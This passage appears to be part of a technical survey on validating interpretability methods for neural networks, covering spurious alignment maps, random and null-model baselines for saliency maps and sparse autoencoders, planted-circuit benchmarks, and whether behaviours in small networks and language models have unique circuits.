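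Now consider the false hypothesis that the model uses gender to choose the verb, with "is" for men and "are" for women. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, (gender, number). Negative values mean masculine and singular, positive values mean feminine and plural, and the verb depends only on the sign of the number coordinate. The base is a sentence about a man, at (−2, −1), and the source is a sentence about a woman, at (2, −1). The researcher swaps along the direction (1, 1)/√2:

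- The base is at −3/√2 along this direction and the source is at 1/√2, a difference of 4/√2.
- Moving the base that far along the direction adds (2, 2).
- The result is (−2, −1) + (2, 2) = (0, 1).

The number coordinate is now positive, so the model writes "are" even though both subjects were singular. The model never uses gender to compute number, but the swap changed the number coordinate because the subjects differed in gender.

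Besides this swap, the test should include swaps between two subjects of the same gender, which should leave the verb unchanged. If two masculine subjects were at (−4, −1) and (−1, −1), swapping the second into the first would raise its number coordinate by 1.5, to 0.5, and wrongly produce "are". The false hypothesis passes the whole test only if the two genders are far enough apart compared with the variation within each.

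A general linear map makes this easier to achieve than a rotation does. For a swap of one coordinate, the result is

h_new = h_base + [r · (h_source − h_base)] w

where r is the direction that the swap reads from and w is the direction that it writes to. A rotation forces r and w to be the same. In the gender example, it can therefore change the number coordinate by at most half the difference in gender. If the base were at (−2, −3) and the source at (2, −3), no rotation could make the number coordinate positive, since it could rise only to −1. An invertible linear map allows different directions, provided that r · w = 1. With r = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1), the swap moves the base to (2, 1), and the verb becomes plural.

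Sutter and colleagues prove that a suitable linear map passes every swap if one direction separates the inputs into two groups, a different direction steers the output, and

gap / spread > (m + t) / s

Here s is the smallest distance between the groups along the separating direction, and spread is the largest distance within a group. The value t is how far the steering coordinate must go in either direction to settle the output, m is the largest size of that coordinate on ordinary inputs, and gap is the smallest distance between an ordinary input and the threshold. Suppose every number coordinate is −1, the threshold is 0.5 and the genders are at least 4 apart. Then gap is 0.5 and the right-hand side is 1.5/4, so a spurious linear map exists whenever the spread within each gender is below about 1.33. The researchers prove a similar result for rotations, under stricter conditions.

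Unlike a disconnected direction, gender can have a function in the model, such as choosing between "he" and "she". The number direction isn't dormant either, because it varies whenever the text contains plural subjects. The edited activation may therefore resemble one the model produces normally, and a search for a null-space component may find nothing.

### Parasites in trained models

The researchers looked for parasite features using maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. Each map rotates the activation, applies a linear function to just two of the new coordinates and swaps one of them. They trained these maps on 400 pairs of sentences with singular subjects, then tested them on 50 new pairs.

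In Pythia-1B, the maps used gender to control the verb's number across many layers, more effectively than rotations did. In the best layer of Qwen2-1.5B, a swap raised the odds of the intended verb form about 17-fold, compared with about 8-fold for rotations. In GPT-2 medium, the two kinds of map did about equally well (12-fold and 13-fold), so a rotation can be enough. For comparison, swaps of real grammatical number in Pythia-1B raised the odds about 74-fold. These changes in odds don't show how often the model would have switched verb forms.

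A second experiment concerned a hypothesis that researchers had taken seriously, which is that models add two-digit numbers as people do, carrying a one if the units add up to 10 or more. The MIB benchmark includes a test for this "carry" variable. For example, 27 + 64 = 91 involves a carry and 18 + 11 = 29 doesn't, so swapping the second sum's carry into the first should change 91 to 81. Llama-3.1-8B gets more than 99% of these sums right, but attempts to find a carry variable in it using rotations had failed.

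The more flexible maps succeeded, apparently finding a variable that rotations had missed, but they also succeeded with implausible hypotheses. Sutter and colleagues trained the same kind of map to make a carry worth a number from 1 to 9 instead of 10. If it were worth 3, for instance, removing it should change 91 to 88. No sensible method of addition works this way, but the maps achieved at least 96.6% accuracy for every number.

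They also deleted the two dimensions they had found with the carry map. The model's accuracy on addition fell from 99.1% to 98.8%, while deleting random pairs of dimensions left it at 99.12% on average, with a standard deviation of 0.13 points. The deleted dimensions may have mattered slightly, but the model was almost as accurate without them. The researchers note that other components could have compensated for the loss.

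The gender result is clearly spurious because the hypothesis contradicts English grammar and the model's own behaviour. The carry result is harder to judge, since a carry should add ten to the answer. The experiments with other numbers show that a high IIA for this kind of map is poor evidence for a carry variable, but they don't show that Llama lacks one. The model might encode the carry non-linearly, as Sutter and colleagues acknowledge.

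### Restrictions and checks

The more flexible the map, the less a successful match says about the network.

| Alignment map | What it assumes about a variable | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons | It has its own neurons | Misses variables spread over many neurons |
| Rotations | The same direction carries the information and its effect | Dormant pathways and some parasite features |
| Invertible linear maps | The information and its effect may have different directions | More parasite features |
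| Any invertible function | Almost nothing | Can match almost any algorithm |

A failed match is more informative with a flexible map than with a simple one, but even a flexible map can fail because of poor training. In the network that judges whether two pairs of objects have the same relation, the algorithm that stores the first object's identity stayed at around 50% IIA even with non-linear maps. Further tests suggested that the network did encode that object, but that the trained map wasn't powerful enough to use it.

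Testing on new material exposes maps that have memorised their training examples. In the main indirect-object experiments, the training and test sentences differed but used the same names. When Sutter and colleagues used separate sets of names, the non-linear map failed on the randomly initialised 410-million-parameter model. On the trained model, the non-linear map still scored perfectly, and a linear map did reasonably well.

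Parasite features can pass this check because they rely on directions that many inputs share. In another experiment, *Parasite Features* had Llama judge the sentiment of sentences such as "The concert was impressive and rewarding". A map learned to change the judgement according to whether the subject was food or entertainment, although the topic should not affect sentiment. Swapping between the two topics raised the odds of the intended judgement 37-fold, even though none of the test nouns or adjectives had appeared in training.

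Testing the same kind of map on an untrained copy of the network, with random weights, shows how well the map can score without a learned mechanism. If it scores 100% on the untrained copy, then a score of 100% on the trained model is little evidence that the model learned the hypothesized mechanism. A low score on the untrained copy is less conclusive, because a parasite feature may depend on a steering direction that exists only after training.

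**Testing the two directions separately** is the most direct check for a dormant pathway or a parasite feature. The researcher first moves the activation only along the direction that separates the inputs. In the gender example, this moves the base from (−2, −1) to (2, −1), and the verb stays singular. The researcher then checks whether the two kinds of input differ along the direction that steers the output. In this example they don't, since both have a number coordinate of −1.

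Sutter and colleagues did something similar for their trained maps by moving activations to points across the two-dimensional plane and recording each output. For genuine number agreement, ordinary prompts already lay in the region that produced their own verb form. For the gender and carry maps, one diagonal separated the inputs and the perpendicular diagonal controlled the output. This is a warning sign that the hypothesis is false, but it isn't proof, because later layers could still connect the two directions. Moving activations along only the separating direction tests for such a connection, although backup components could hide the effect.

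Testing a hypothesis known to be false shows whether the chosen kind of map can be used to distinguish true hypotheses from false ones. The researcher trains the same kind of map, with the same amount of data, on an algorithm that the network can't plausibly be using. Sutter and colleagues, for example, used an algorithm in which a carry was worth 3. This test doesn't require a theory of how the network encodes its variables.

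## Random baselines, null models and planted mechanisms

Researchers can check any validation method by applying it to a system in which there is nothing to find. For example, if an alignment map scores 100% on a network with random weights, the test is flawed. Researchers can also apply the method to a system whose mechanism they built themselves and see whether it recovers that mechanism.

### Saliency maps on random networks

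The practice began with image classifiers. A saliency map highlights the pixels that supposedly mattered for a network's answer, and researchers often judged these maps by eye. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of trained networks with random ones, layer by layer from output to input, and recomputed the maps at each stage. A map that reflects what the network has learned should change as the learned weights are replaced.

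Maps from Guided Backpropagation, a popular method, hardly changed no matter how much of the network was random. They resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines the shapes in an image without any training. An outline of a bird looks like a good explanation for the answer "bird", regardless of how the network reached it. Maps of plain gradients, which measure how much a small change in each pixel would affect the answer, did change when parts of the network were random.

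Maps from two other methods kept the bird's outline, but their signs, which show whether a pixel counted for or against the answer, almost immediately lost all relation to those in the original map. Both methods multiply a gradient by the image itself, so the outline stays visible even when the gradient is meaningless. Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels, which a network can only memorise, and again found maps that looked plausible.

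The outcome of such a check can depend on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) describes images that contain several objects, only one of which determines the label. Guided Backpropagation highlighted that object, and its maps differed from those of a random network, so it passed the check.

### SAEs trained on random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the same idea to SAEs. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on altered versions of each model. Some versions had entirely random weights, and another kept only the trained token embeddings, the vectors that initially represent each token. As a control, they ran the trained model but gave every occurrence of a token a new random vector.

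They scored explanations of 100 features per SAE, mostly by fuzzing, and present the results as curves without average scores.

| Metric | Trained model | Random weights | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing score | High | Similar in large models, lower in the smallest | Near chance |
| Accuracy of reconstruction | High | Broadly similar | Often far lower |
| Spread of a feature's activation over different tokens | Grows in later layers | Small, with no growth in later layers | Large throughout |
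| Share of the model's performance that the reconstruction preserves | Similar to published SAEs | Not meaningful, since the model can't predict text anyway | Not meaningful |

A random network can have interpretable features because it preserves structure in its input. Suppose a token's vector is x = Dz, where z lists the few properties the token has and the columns of D are their directions. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z, which has the same few properties in new directions, and an SAE can find them. Features found in random networks included ones for the words "small" and "tasks". In the control, a token no longer has a consistent vector, so this structure is removed.

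The explanation "active on the word 'small'" can therefore be true of a random network, because the network's activations do carry that information. The experiment shows that a high average score isn't enough to conclude that the SAE has found something the model learned to compute.

Heap and colleagues did find a difference between trained and random networks in how widely features spread over tokens, which they measured as entropy. A feature active on only one token has zero entropy. In the trained 6.9-billion-parameter model, a feature for "black" in an early layer had a fuzzing score of 0.99 and an entropy of 0.10, while a feature for parts of people's names in a later layer had a score of 0.90 and an entropy of 0.64. Features with both high scores and high entropy appeared only in trained models. Heap and colleagues don't claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained models than in random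 ones, and they cite earlier studies of one-layer transformers and chess models in which the trained networks clearly did better.

### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language model intact and randomised parts of the SAE instead. An SAE's encoder determines which text activates each feature, and its decoder holds the dictionary vectors. They compared ordinary SAEs with three restricted kinds:

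- *Frozen decoder:* the dictionary vectors stay at random values, and the encoder learns.
- *Frozen encoder:* the directions that activate the features stay random, and the SAE learns only the thresholds and the dictionary.
- *Soft-frozen decoder:* the dictionary vectors can move, but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points.

The table gives averages over three training runs for one SAE architecture in layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Explained variance is the share of the variation in activations that the SAE reproduces. The probe uses only the most relevant feature, and guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5. The editing score measures whether changing features can, for example, make the model place Paris in Japan while still saying that its people speak French.

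| SAE | Explained variance | Probing accuracy | Editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

In a single run, a language model used explanations of the features to tell passages that activated a feature from passages that didn't. Its average accuracy was 0.90 for the fully trained SAE and 0.88 for the soft-frozen one. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7.

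In significance tests across several models and layers, trained SAEs did better than the baselines in all 30 comparisons of explained variance and in 41 of 60 on probing and editing. Korznikov and colleagues' conclusion that the baselines match trained SAEs is therefore too strong. Their headline figures use whichever baseline did best on each metric.

The baselines also learn a good deal. Probing depends on when features are active, which the frozen-decoder SAE can still learn. The frozen encoder is therefore the fairer comparison for this metric, and its accuracy was 0.138 above chance, compared with 0.221 for the trained SAE. The soft-frozen decoder can also change substantially. A vector with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a similarity of 0.6 to a direction at right angles to that starting point, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304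 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. However, tightening the limit from 0.8 to 0.95, which reduces the 0.6 to 0.31, lowered the editing score only from 0.728 to 0.681.

The editing results from a later layer of Gemma and from Llama-3-8B are less informative, because even the trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53, and an edit that does nothing scores 0.5. The score averages success at changing the target, which is 0 for such an edit, with success at leaving everything else unchanged, which is 1.

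The experiments show that a random encoder can reach a probing accuracy of 0.64, because researchers pick the best of 73,728 features for each concept and some will fit by chance. A trained sparse autoencoder's score is therefore useful evidence only to the extent that it exceeds this baseline.

This check can also show that a finding holds but doesn't depend on the SAE. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) reports using an SAE to distinguish the effect of fine-tuning a model on example answers from ordinary differences between training runs. The analysis also detected the effect when random directions replaced the SAE's encoder. The paper therefore treats the result as evidence about fine-tuning, not about the SAE's features, though it tried only one set of random directions.

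### A significance test for interpretations

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found places in its brain where activity seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures, because it tested many places without allowing for chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has a similar problem and proposes a general test:

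1. Apply the interpretability method to the trained network and record its score.
2. Build B null models, which keep the network's architecture but lack the mechanism in question. Random weights are one option.
3. Run the whole method again on each null model, including any training of probes or search for circuits.
4. Calculate p = (1 + number of null scores at least as high) / (B + 1).

Suppose a probe reaches 80% accuracy on the trained network and at least 80% on four of 99 null models. Then p = (1 + 4)/(99 + 1) = 0.05. If the trained network were no different from the null models, it would be equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks, so it would rank in the top five with probability 0.05. An alignment map that scores 100% on the trained network and on every random one has a p-value of 1.

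The smallest possible p-value with B null models is 1/(B + 1), so 20 null models are just enough to get below 0.05. Testing many layers requires more null models, because each test adds a chance of a false positive. With 12 independent tests at the 0.05 level, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. A common correction divides the threshold by the number of tests. Here that gives 0.05/12, which requires at least 239 null models.

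*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies the test to three kinds of probe, with 100 null models each:

- *Sentiment of film reviews in BERT.* Probes on every layer did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on BERT with random weights. The advantage over the random networks did grow in later layers.
- *Parts of speech in BERT.* Only the middle layers were significantly better than the random networks.
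- *Locations of places in Pythia-160M.* The null models kept the trained embeddings. A probe on the embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in latitude and longitude. After the random layers this fell to about 38%, while the trained layers improved it slightly, and the difference was clear by the final layers.

The sentiment result is consistent with BERT's activations containing information about sentiment. Words like "terrible" reveal much of the sentiment, and a random network passes along information about words. The test measures what the trained layers add to the information already available.

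The choice of null model therefore determines the question.

| Null model | What it keeps | What a significantly higher score on the trained network suggests |
|---|---|---|
| All weights random | Architecture and input text | Training contributed something, perhaps only in the embeddings |
| Random layers, trained embeddings | What training stored about each token | The trained layers add something |
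| One block random | Everything learned elsewhere | That block matters for the result |
| Partly trained network | What the model learned early | The result depends on later training |
| Shuffled labels | The network and its activations | The probe isn't just fitting arbitrary labels |
| Randomly rotated activations | All distances and angles between activations | The individual neurons matter, not just the space they span |

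A method can pass with one null model and fail with another. For example, a linear probe usually does equally well on rotated activations because its weights can be rotated to match. This doesn't count against the claim that the information is present. The paper calls beating random networks a low bar. A small p-value rules out only one null model, and a wrong interpretation of a trained network can easily get a small p-value.

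### Networks with a planted algorithm

A random network can expose a method that reports mechanisms that aren't there. Testing whether a method identifies the correct mechanism requires a network whose algorithm researchers already know. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) introduced a compiler that turns short programs into transformer weights without training.

One program compiled with Tracr calculates the fraction of letters so far that are "x", as does the network that Miller and colleagues tested. For the input "xacx", the answers are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. Tracr translates the program's first step into an MLP layer that marks each letter with 1 if it is "x" and 0 otherwise, and the second into an attention head that averages the marks up to each position. It gives every variable its own dimensions in the residual stream, so the marks occupy one dimension and the fractions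 another. A researcher can then check whether a circuit search finds this MLP layer and this head.

Circuit methods have done well on compiled networks in Miller and colleagues' comparison of automated searches and in Shi and colleagues' statistical tests. But these networks are unusually easy to interpret because most of their weights are zero and no two variables share a direction. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) adds that they often have more layers than the program needs. Lindner and colleagues tried to make them more realistic by compressing the residual stream into fewer dimensions, but that leaves unused components at zero.

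In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) trained 86 small transformers to contain known circuits. They assigned each step of a program to a component, such as an attention head. During training, they ran interchange interventions and penalised the network when its output differed from the program's.

This isn't enough by itself, because components with no assigned step can still help calculate the answer, which would make the "known" circuit wrong. Gupta and colleagues found such components in networks trained this way, so they added a second penalty for wrong answers after swapping the activation of an unassigned component. They trained the main networks until both kinds of swap gave the right output every time on held-out inputs.

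In a comparison of search methods on 16 of these networks, testing connections one at a time clearly beat learning a mask over components (p ≈ 0.0004). Earlier comparisons had left this difference uncertain. Basic attribution patching did poorly, but a version that combines gradients from several points between the two inputs was competitive with testing connections one at a time.

The trained networks resemble ordinary networks more closely than compiled networks do. Their weights have a distribution similar to that of ordinary networks. When Gupta and colleagues removed the components that a circuit search had rejected, the trained networks' accuracy also tracked that of ordinary networks more closely.

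Models with planted circuits still differ from language models in ways that matter for validation. Each does only one task, which leaves too few features for superposition. The second penalty also discourages backup components, since any component that could change the answer would have to be part of the circuit. The benchmark therefore would not penalize a method that overlooks backups, as many do in GPT-2. Components not assigned to the circuit can still supply a constant that the answer depends on, so zero ablation might wrongly include them. Because planted circuits are an easy case, failure on one is stronger evidence against a method than success is evidence that it would work on a language model.

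### Synthetic features

Researchers can test SAEs in a similar way by generating artificial activations from features they chose. Korznikov and colleagues drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each activation a weighted sum of about 20 of them. They set the SAEs to have the correct number of features and the correct average number active at once. They counted a feature as recovered if its cosine similarity with some dictionary vector was above 0.8.

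| Synthetic data | SAE architecture | Explained variance | Features recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| All features equally common | TopK | Not stated | 99.9% |
| All features equally common | BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka | About 0.67 | Almost none |
| Some features far more common | TopK | About 0.71 | 43% |
| Some features far more common | BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka | About 0.71 | 7–9% |

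TopK keeps the same number of features active for every input, whereas BatchTopK, for example, fixes only the average over a batch. In the second dataset, the most common features could be active about 20,000 times as often as the rarest, and the SAEs recovered almost only the common ones. TopK found several times as many of the true features as the other architectures but reproduced the activations equally well, so explained variance can't show whether an SAE has found the right features.

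The failures aren't inevitable. TopK's near-perfect score shows that the first dataset contained enough information to recover the features. Heap and colleagues also report near-perfect recovery of 512 features in 256 dimensions, but only when the penalty on active features was within a certain range. That test had two features per dimension, compared with 32 in the harder test.

On Gemma's activations, the frozen versions of TopK again came close to the trained one, so Korznikov and colleagues suspect that TopK's success is an artefact of the synthetic data. But this inference relies on metrics that they consider unable to detect whether an SAE has learned the right features. TopK might have found more of Gemma's features without any of those metrics showing it.

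Activations in the synthetic data are also sums of separate directions, and features occur independently. But in text, features for French and for French legal terms would often occur together. On a separate benchmark with correlated features, TopK again came closest to the true features, with an average best similarity of 0.83 at its better setting, compared with 0.38 to 0.50 for the others. Neither dataset tests how an SAE handles circular arrangements like the days of the week.

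Related evidence comes from real activations, where the true features are unknown. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, trained TopK SAEs on GPT-2 and measured how often a feature that was active on a text stayed active on a paraphrase. Raising the number of features allowed per token from 32 to 128 reduced this rate from 64.5% to 49.7% for rare features, while reconstruction improved. Some rare features may respond to particular wording, and a paraphrase should switch those off, but that wouldn't explain why the rate fell as reconstruction improved.

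## Whether a behaviour has only one circuit

When researchers plant a circuit in a network, they know which circuit is correct. In an ordinary trained network, several circuits may pass the same tests. The network may do the task in more than one way, or the tests may be too weak to reject the wrong circuits.

### Every explanation of a tiny network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough for a computer to check every possible circuit. Their main example computes exclusive or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two inputs, A and B, is true. It has two hidden layers of three neurons each. They searched it in two ways:

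- *Circuit first.* They ran every subset of neurons and connections as a network of its own, with everything else deleted. Of these circuits, 85 computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to read each circuit's neurons as logic gates. A reading treats activations above a threshold as true and the rest as false, and it must be consistent from one layer to the next. Each circuit had 535.8 valid readings on average, or 45,543 in total.
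- *Algorithm first.* They took two formulas for XOR and looked for neurons that could stand for the intermediate values. They accepted only mappings with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%, and found 159, with some for each formula.

Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible if they consist of different algorithms, or of the same algorithm in different parts of the network. By this definition, most of the 45,702 explanations are incompatible with one another.

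As the hidden layers grew from two neurons each to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm-first search. The circuit-first figures are underestimates because the researchers skipped circuits that kept more than about 70% of the network. No network had exactly one circuit-first explanation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one algorithm-first mapping.

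When Méloux and colleagues trained networks to compute several gates at once, the number of explanations fell as the number of gates rose from one to four, with no clear change after that. They had expected networks trained on more gates to have less spare capacity. *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* likewise reports more equivalent circuits in networks with larger hidden layers and more redundant circuits for simpler tasks. Training methods that encourage sparsity were only weakly linked to uniqueness.

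Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s. It was too big to search completely, so they searched its last few layers, which have only three neurons each, and found 3,209 working circuits. Each of these still works when joined to the unaltered earlier layers, so the whole network has at least 3,209 circuits too. But these circuits differ only in the last few layers, so they aren't evidence about the earlier 128-neuron layers.

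### Which explanations conflict

Many of these explanations conflict less than the totals suggest. Méloux and colleagues list all 24 readings of one circuit from another XOR network. Half of the readings describe a certain first-layer neuron as "not both", and the other half describe it as "neither". The two thresholds explain why:

| Inputs that are true | Neuron's activation | Threshold at −0.003 | Threshold at 0.321 |
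|---|---|---|---|
| None | Above 0.321 | True | True |
| One | Between the thresholds | True | False |
| Both | Below −0.003 | False | False |
| Resulting label | | "Not both" | "Neither" |

The neuron has three activation levels, depending on how many inputs are true. Each label merges two of the levels, so both labels are incomplete, but they don't contradict each other.

Other readings differ only in states that no input produces. Two of them use the same thresholds but give the final neuron different gates. If p and q are the values of the two neurons that feed it, one gate is "not p" and the other is "q and not p". These differ only when p and q are both false, which never happens on the four possible inputs. A researcher could create that state by patching the two neurons from different inputs, and the output would then fit one gate better than the other. If readings that assign the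 same values on all four inputs count as one, the 24 reduce to six, which differ only in their thresholds.

The algorithm-first search includes interventions like this. In the same network, only four of 56 formulas for XOR passed, and they are closely related:

| Formula | Relation to the others |
|---|---|
| (Not both) and (at least one) | The basic formula |
| Not (both or neither) | The same, with true and false swapped for the intermediate values |
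| [Not (both or neither)] and (at least one) | Repeats a condition that is already guaranteed |
| Not [(both or neither) or neither] | The previous formula, with values swapped |

All four are versions of one algorithm, and two include a redundant step. Together they have 12 mappings, and the main remaining difference is location, since either of two first-layer neurons can represent "at least one". The circuit-first search found 114,230 readings in this network. The searches considered different sets of candidates, so the stricter test isn't the only reason for the difference in counts.

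The number of circuits is inflated too, because a working circuit and the same circuit with one harmless connection added count as two.

XOR is also an easy test to pass. Two inputs allow only 16 truth tables, so a circuit with a randomly chosen truth table would compute XOR one time in 16. More data wouldn't help much, because the four input combinations are the whole task. Adding noise to the inputs during training cut the average number of circuits from 52 to 29, but the total number of readings rose from 107,000 to 285,000.

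Méloux and colleagues show that a perfect score doesn't guarantee a unique explanation. Their totals don't measure how many different mechanisms a network contains.

### The Lion King neurons

No one can list every circuit in a language model, but researchers can list every subset of a small group of neurons. The interpretability company Goodfire tested one such group in a demonstration for Cammarata's October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which argues that researchers can understand most neurons directly, without an SAE. In the demonstration, as Yavuz describes it, Qwen3-32B answers a riddle about the Pride Lands, the setting of *The Lion King*, with "Scar". After Goodfire removed 18 "Lion King" neurons, the model answered "Simba", and the probability of "Scar" was 0.24. Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers left that probability at 0.91.

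This shows that the group matters, but not whether all 18 neurons are needed or whether other neurons would work equally well. Yavuz studied those questions in smaller models and with different neurons, so the results don't apply directly to Goodfire's group.

Yavuz used questions that take two steps, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The model has to get from the film to Simba, then from Simba to Scar. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and tested all 4,096 subsets of them, replacing the activations in each subset with those from the first step alone ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?"). The answer counts as flipped if the model then ranks "Simba" above "Scar".

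| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions flipped by all 12 neurons | 10 of 11 | 10 of 11 | 8 of 10 |
| Questions flipped by 12 random neurons | 0 of 11 | 0 of 11 | 0 of 10 |
| Neurons in the smallest subset that flips the answer | 1 to 6 | 1 to 8 | 1 to 7 |
| Flipped questions where two subsets with no shared neurons each work | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 8 |

The full group of neurons was rarely necessary, and in many cases two subsets with no neurons in common could each flip the answer. Yavuz identified these subsets from the scores of the two answers, without checking what the model would write. For the Lion King question in Qwen, Yavuz did check what the model would write for four subsets, and all four contained the same two neurons.

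Separate subsets of neurons can each flip the model's answer without being separate mechanisms. The neurons' effects roughly add up, and the answer flips once the total exceeds the model's margin between the two answers. Suppose each of the 12 neurons lowers the margin by 0.5. If the margin is 2, any five neurons flip the answer, and the group contains two separate sets of five. If the margin is 4, it takes nine neurons, and any two sets of nine must overlap. The number of separate sets changes with the margin, although the neurons do the same thing in both cases.

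This arithmetic may also explain why Yavuz found separate subsets more often when the model was less confident. Across the three models, separate subsets existed for 13 of 15 questions with a margin below 4, but for only 4 of 13 with a larger margin. Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing some of the results and describes the link with confidence as exploratory. If effects add up exactly, two separate subsets can each flip the answer only when the whole group's effect is more than twice the margin, which is easier when the margin is small.

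Some of the flips may also come from damage, because patching in activations from an unrelated two-step question typically removed 85% to 92% of the margin. The neurons were still fairly specific to their own question. When Yavuz patched the same neurons on a different question, using activations from that question's first step, this typically removed only 9% to 18% of the margin.

### Nearly separate circuits in GPT-2

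In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) looked for different circuits for the same task. They searched GPT-2 for a set of connections that could do the indirect-object task with every other connection set to zero, then searched again with a penalty for reusing those connections.

Two of the resulting circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, produced the correct name every time. They shared 96 connections, or 4.1% of the connections in either circuit. Two random circuits of these sizes would share only about 46, though Chen and colleagues call the observed overlap close to chance.

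They also found pairs of circuits with little overlap for the other tasks they tried, and concluded that a task doesn't have one privileged mechanism. They distinguish their result from backup heads because they believe all their circuits are active during normal operation. But they tested each circuit with the rest of the network set to zero, which is far from normal operation.

If the two circuits were independent ways of doing the task, the model should still be able to do it with either one removed. Chen and colleagues' figures suggest it can't. Removing the smaller circuit left 93% of the other circuit's connections and most of the network in place, but accuracy fell to 46%, about chance. The circuits may depend on some of the connections they share, or removing over a thousand connections may disrupt the rest of the network. By contrast, GPT-2 kept nearly all of its margin without its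 three name movers, as expected of a model with redundant components.

A small overlap can also contain the connections that matter most. Across 20 searches with the penalty, the circuits used 7,382 different connections, and only 11 appeared in all of them. Twenty random circuits of the same size would almost certainly have no connection common to all 20, although Chen and colleagues treat the overlap as negligible. The 11 shared connections alone gave the right answer more than 90% of the time.

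Just three of the connections gave the right answer 86.7% of the time. They form a path from the input through the first MLP layer and one attention head to the output. Wang and colleagues had classed this head as a negative name mover, which lowers the score of whatever name it attends to. Because the inputs that direct its attention are cut, the head probably attends to every word equally. It would then lower the repeated name's score twice and the correct name's score once, which favours the correct name. If so, the three connections get the right answer by a shortcut that differs from the head's usual role.

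Chen and colleagues argue that even this core isn't essential. Removing any one of the three connections from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or above. But removing any two reduced accuracy to about 31%, so the single removals show only that the remaining two connections can compensate for the missing one.

They also searched for circuits without any of the three. The search failed on the full task but worked when they split the sentences by the order of the names. In one order the correct name always comes first, as in "Mary and John ... John gave a drink to", and in the other it always comes second. A circuit tested on only one order could therefore succeed by always outputting the name in that position, without detecting which name is repeated.

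Stricter tests made the circuits more alike. Using another search method, Chen and colleagues compared circuits that only had to choose the right name with circuits that had to match all of GPT-2's output probabilities. The lowest overlap between any two circuits was 6.4% in the first group and 34.0% in the second. They suggest that matching all the probabilities forces circuits to keep connections that have nothing to do with the task. That may be true, but the result also means that much of the variety came from requiring the circuits to reproduce so little of the model's behaviour.

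Even with a fixed criterion, one search algorithm found different circuits when Chen and colleagues changed only the order in which it considered the attention heads in each layer. When the algorithm replaced removed activations with values from another prompt, 174 of the 608 connections it selected in at least one run appeared in every run. When it set removed activations to zero instead, 302 of 6,951 did.

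Chen and colleagues also prove, under certain assumptions, that many circuits with little overlap must exist. The proof relies on the fact that different sets of numbers can have the same sum. If four connections add 1, 2, 3 and 4 to the correct answer's score, the first and last together add 5, and so do the middle two. A large network has so many possible sets of connections that some must have nearly equal sums. The proof assumes that contributions approximately add up and that the model has some margin for error. It concerns circuits with similar outputs and doesn't show that the network uses each one as a separate mechanism.

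### Different circuits for the same computation

Testing two circuits on each other's inputs can show whether they reflect different mechanisms. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* describes such a test for a simple task in which a sequence of words appears twice and the model has to continue the second copy. The researchers sorted words into four groups by how common they were in the training data. In each of five Pythia models, they ran the same circuit search three times for each group and for a mixed control group, which gave 75 circuits.

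Circuits for rarer words were larger in all but the smallest model, which suggested that the circuits were specialised. Circuits for the same frequency group also overlapped slightly more than circuits for different groups. In Pythia-1.4B, the average overlap was 38.5% within a group and 36.6% between groups, so most of the variation between circuits appeared even when the search was repeated on words of similar frequency.

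To see whether the differences mattered, the researchers started with the connections found for every group. They added the connections that were unique to one group and measured how much accuracy improved on each:

transfer efficiency = average improvement on the other groups / improvement on its own group

For example, if connections unique to the rare-word circuit improve accuracy by 10 points on rare words and by an average of 9 points on the other groups, the efficiency is 0.9. If the connections helped only with rare words, the efficiency would be close to 0. The measured values ranged from 0.81 to 0.97, so the supposedly specialised connections helped almost as much with other words. In the four larger models, connections shared by most groups were enough to achieve at least 99% of the circuits' performance. In interchange interventions, activations from different groups could also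 replace one another.

The researchers checked that their tests could detect a real difference. They trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, either copying a word from the prompt or ignoring the prompt and giving a memorised answer. In six of these models, direct ablations confirmed that the rules relied on different components, and the tests found differences in both the circuits and their behaviour. For the copying task, the tests could have missed an advantage smaller than about 1 to 3 percentage points, or specialisation in features inside a component.

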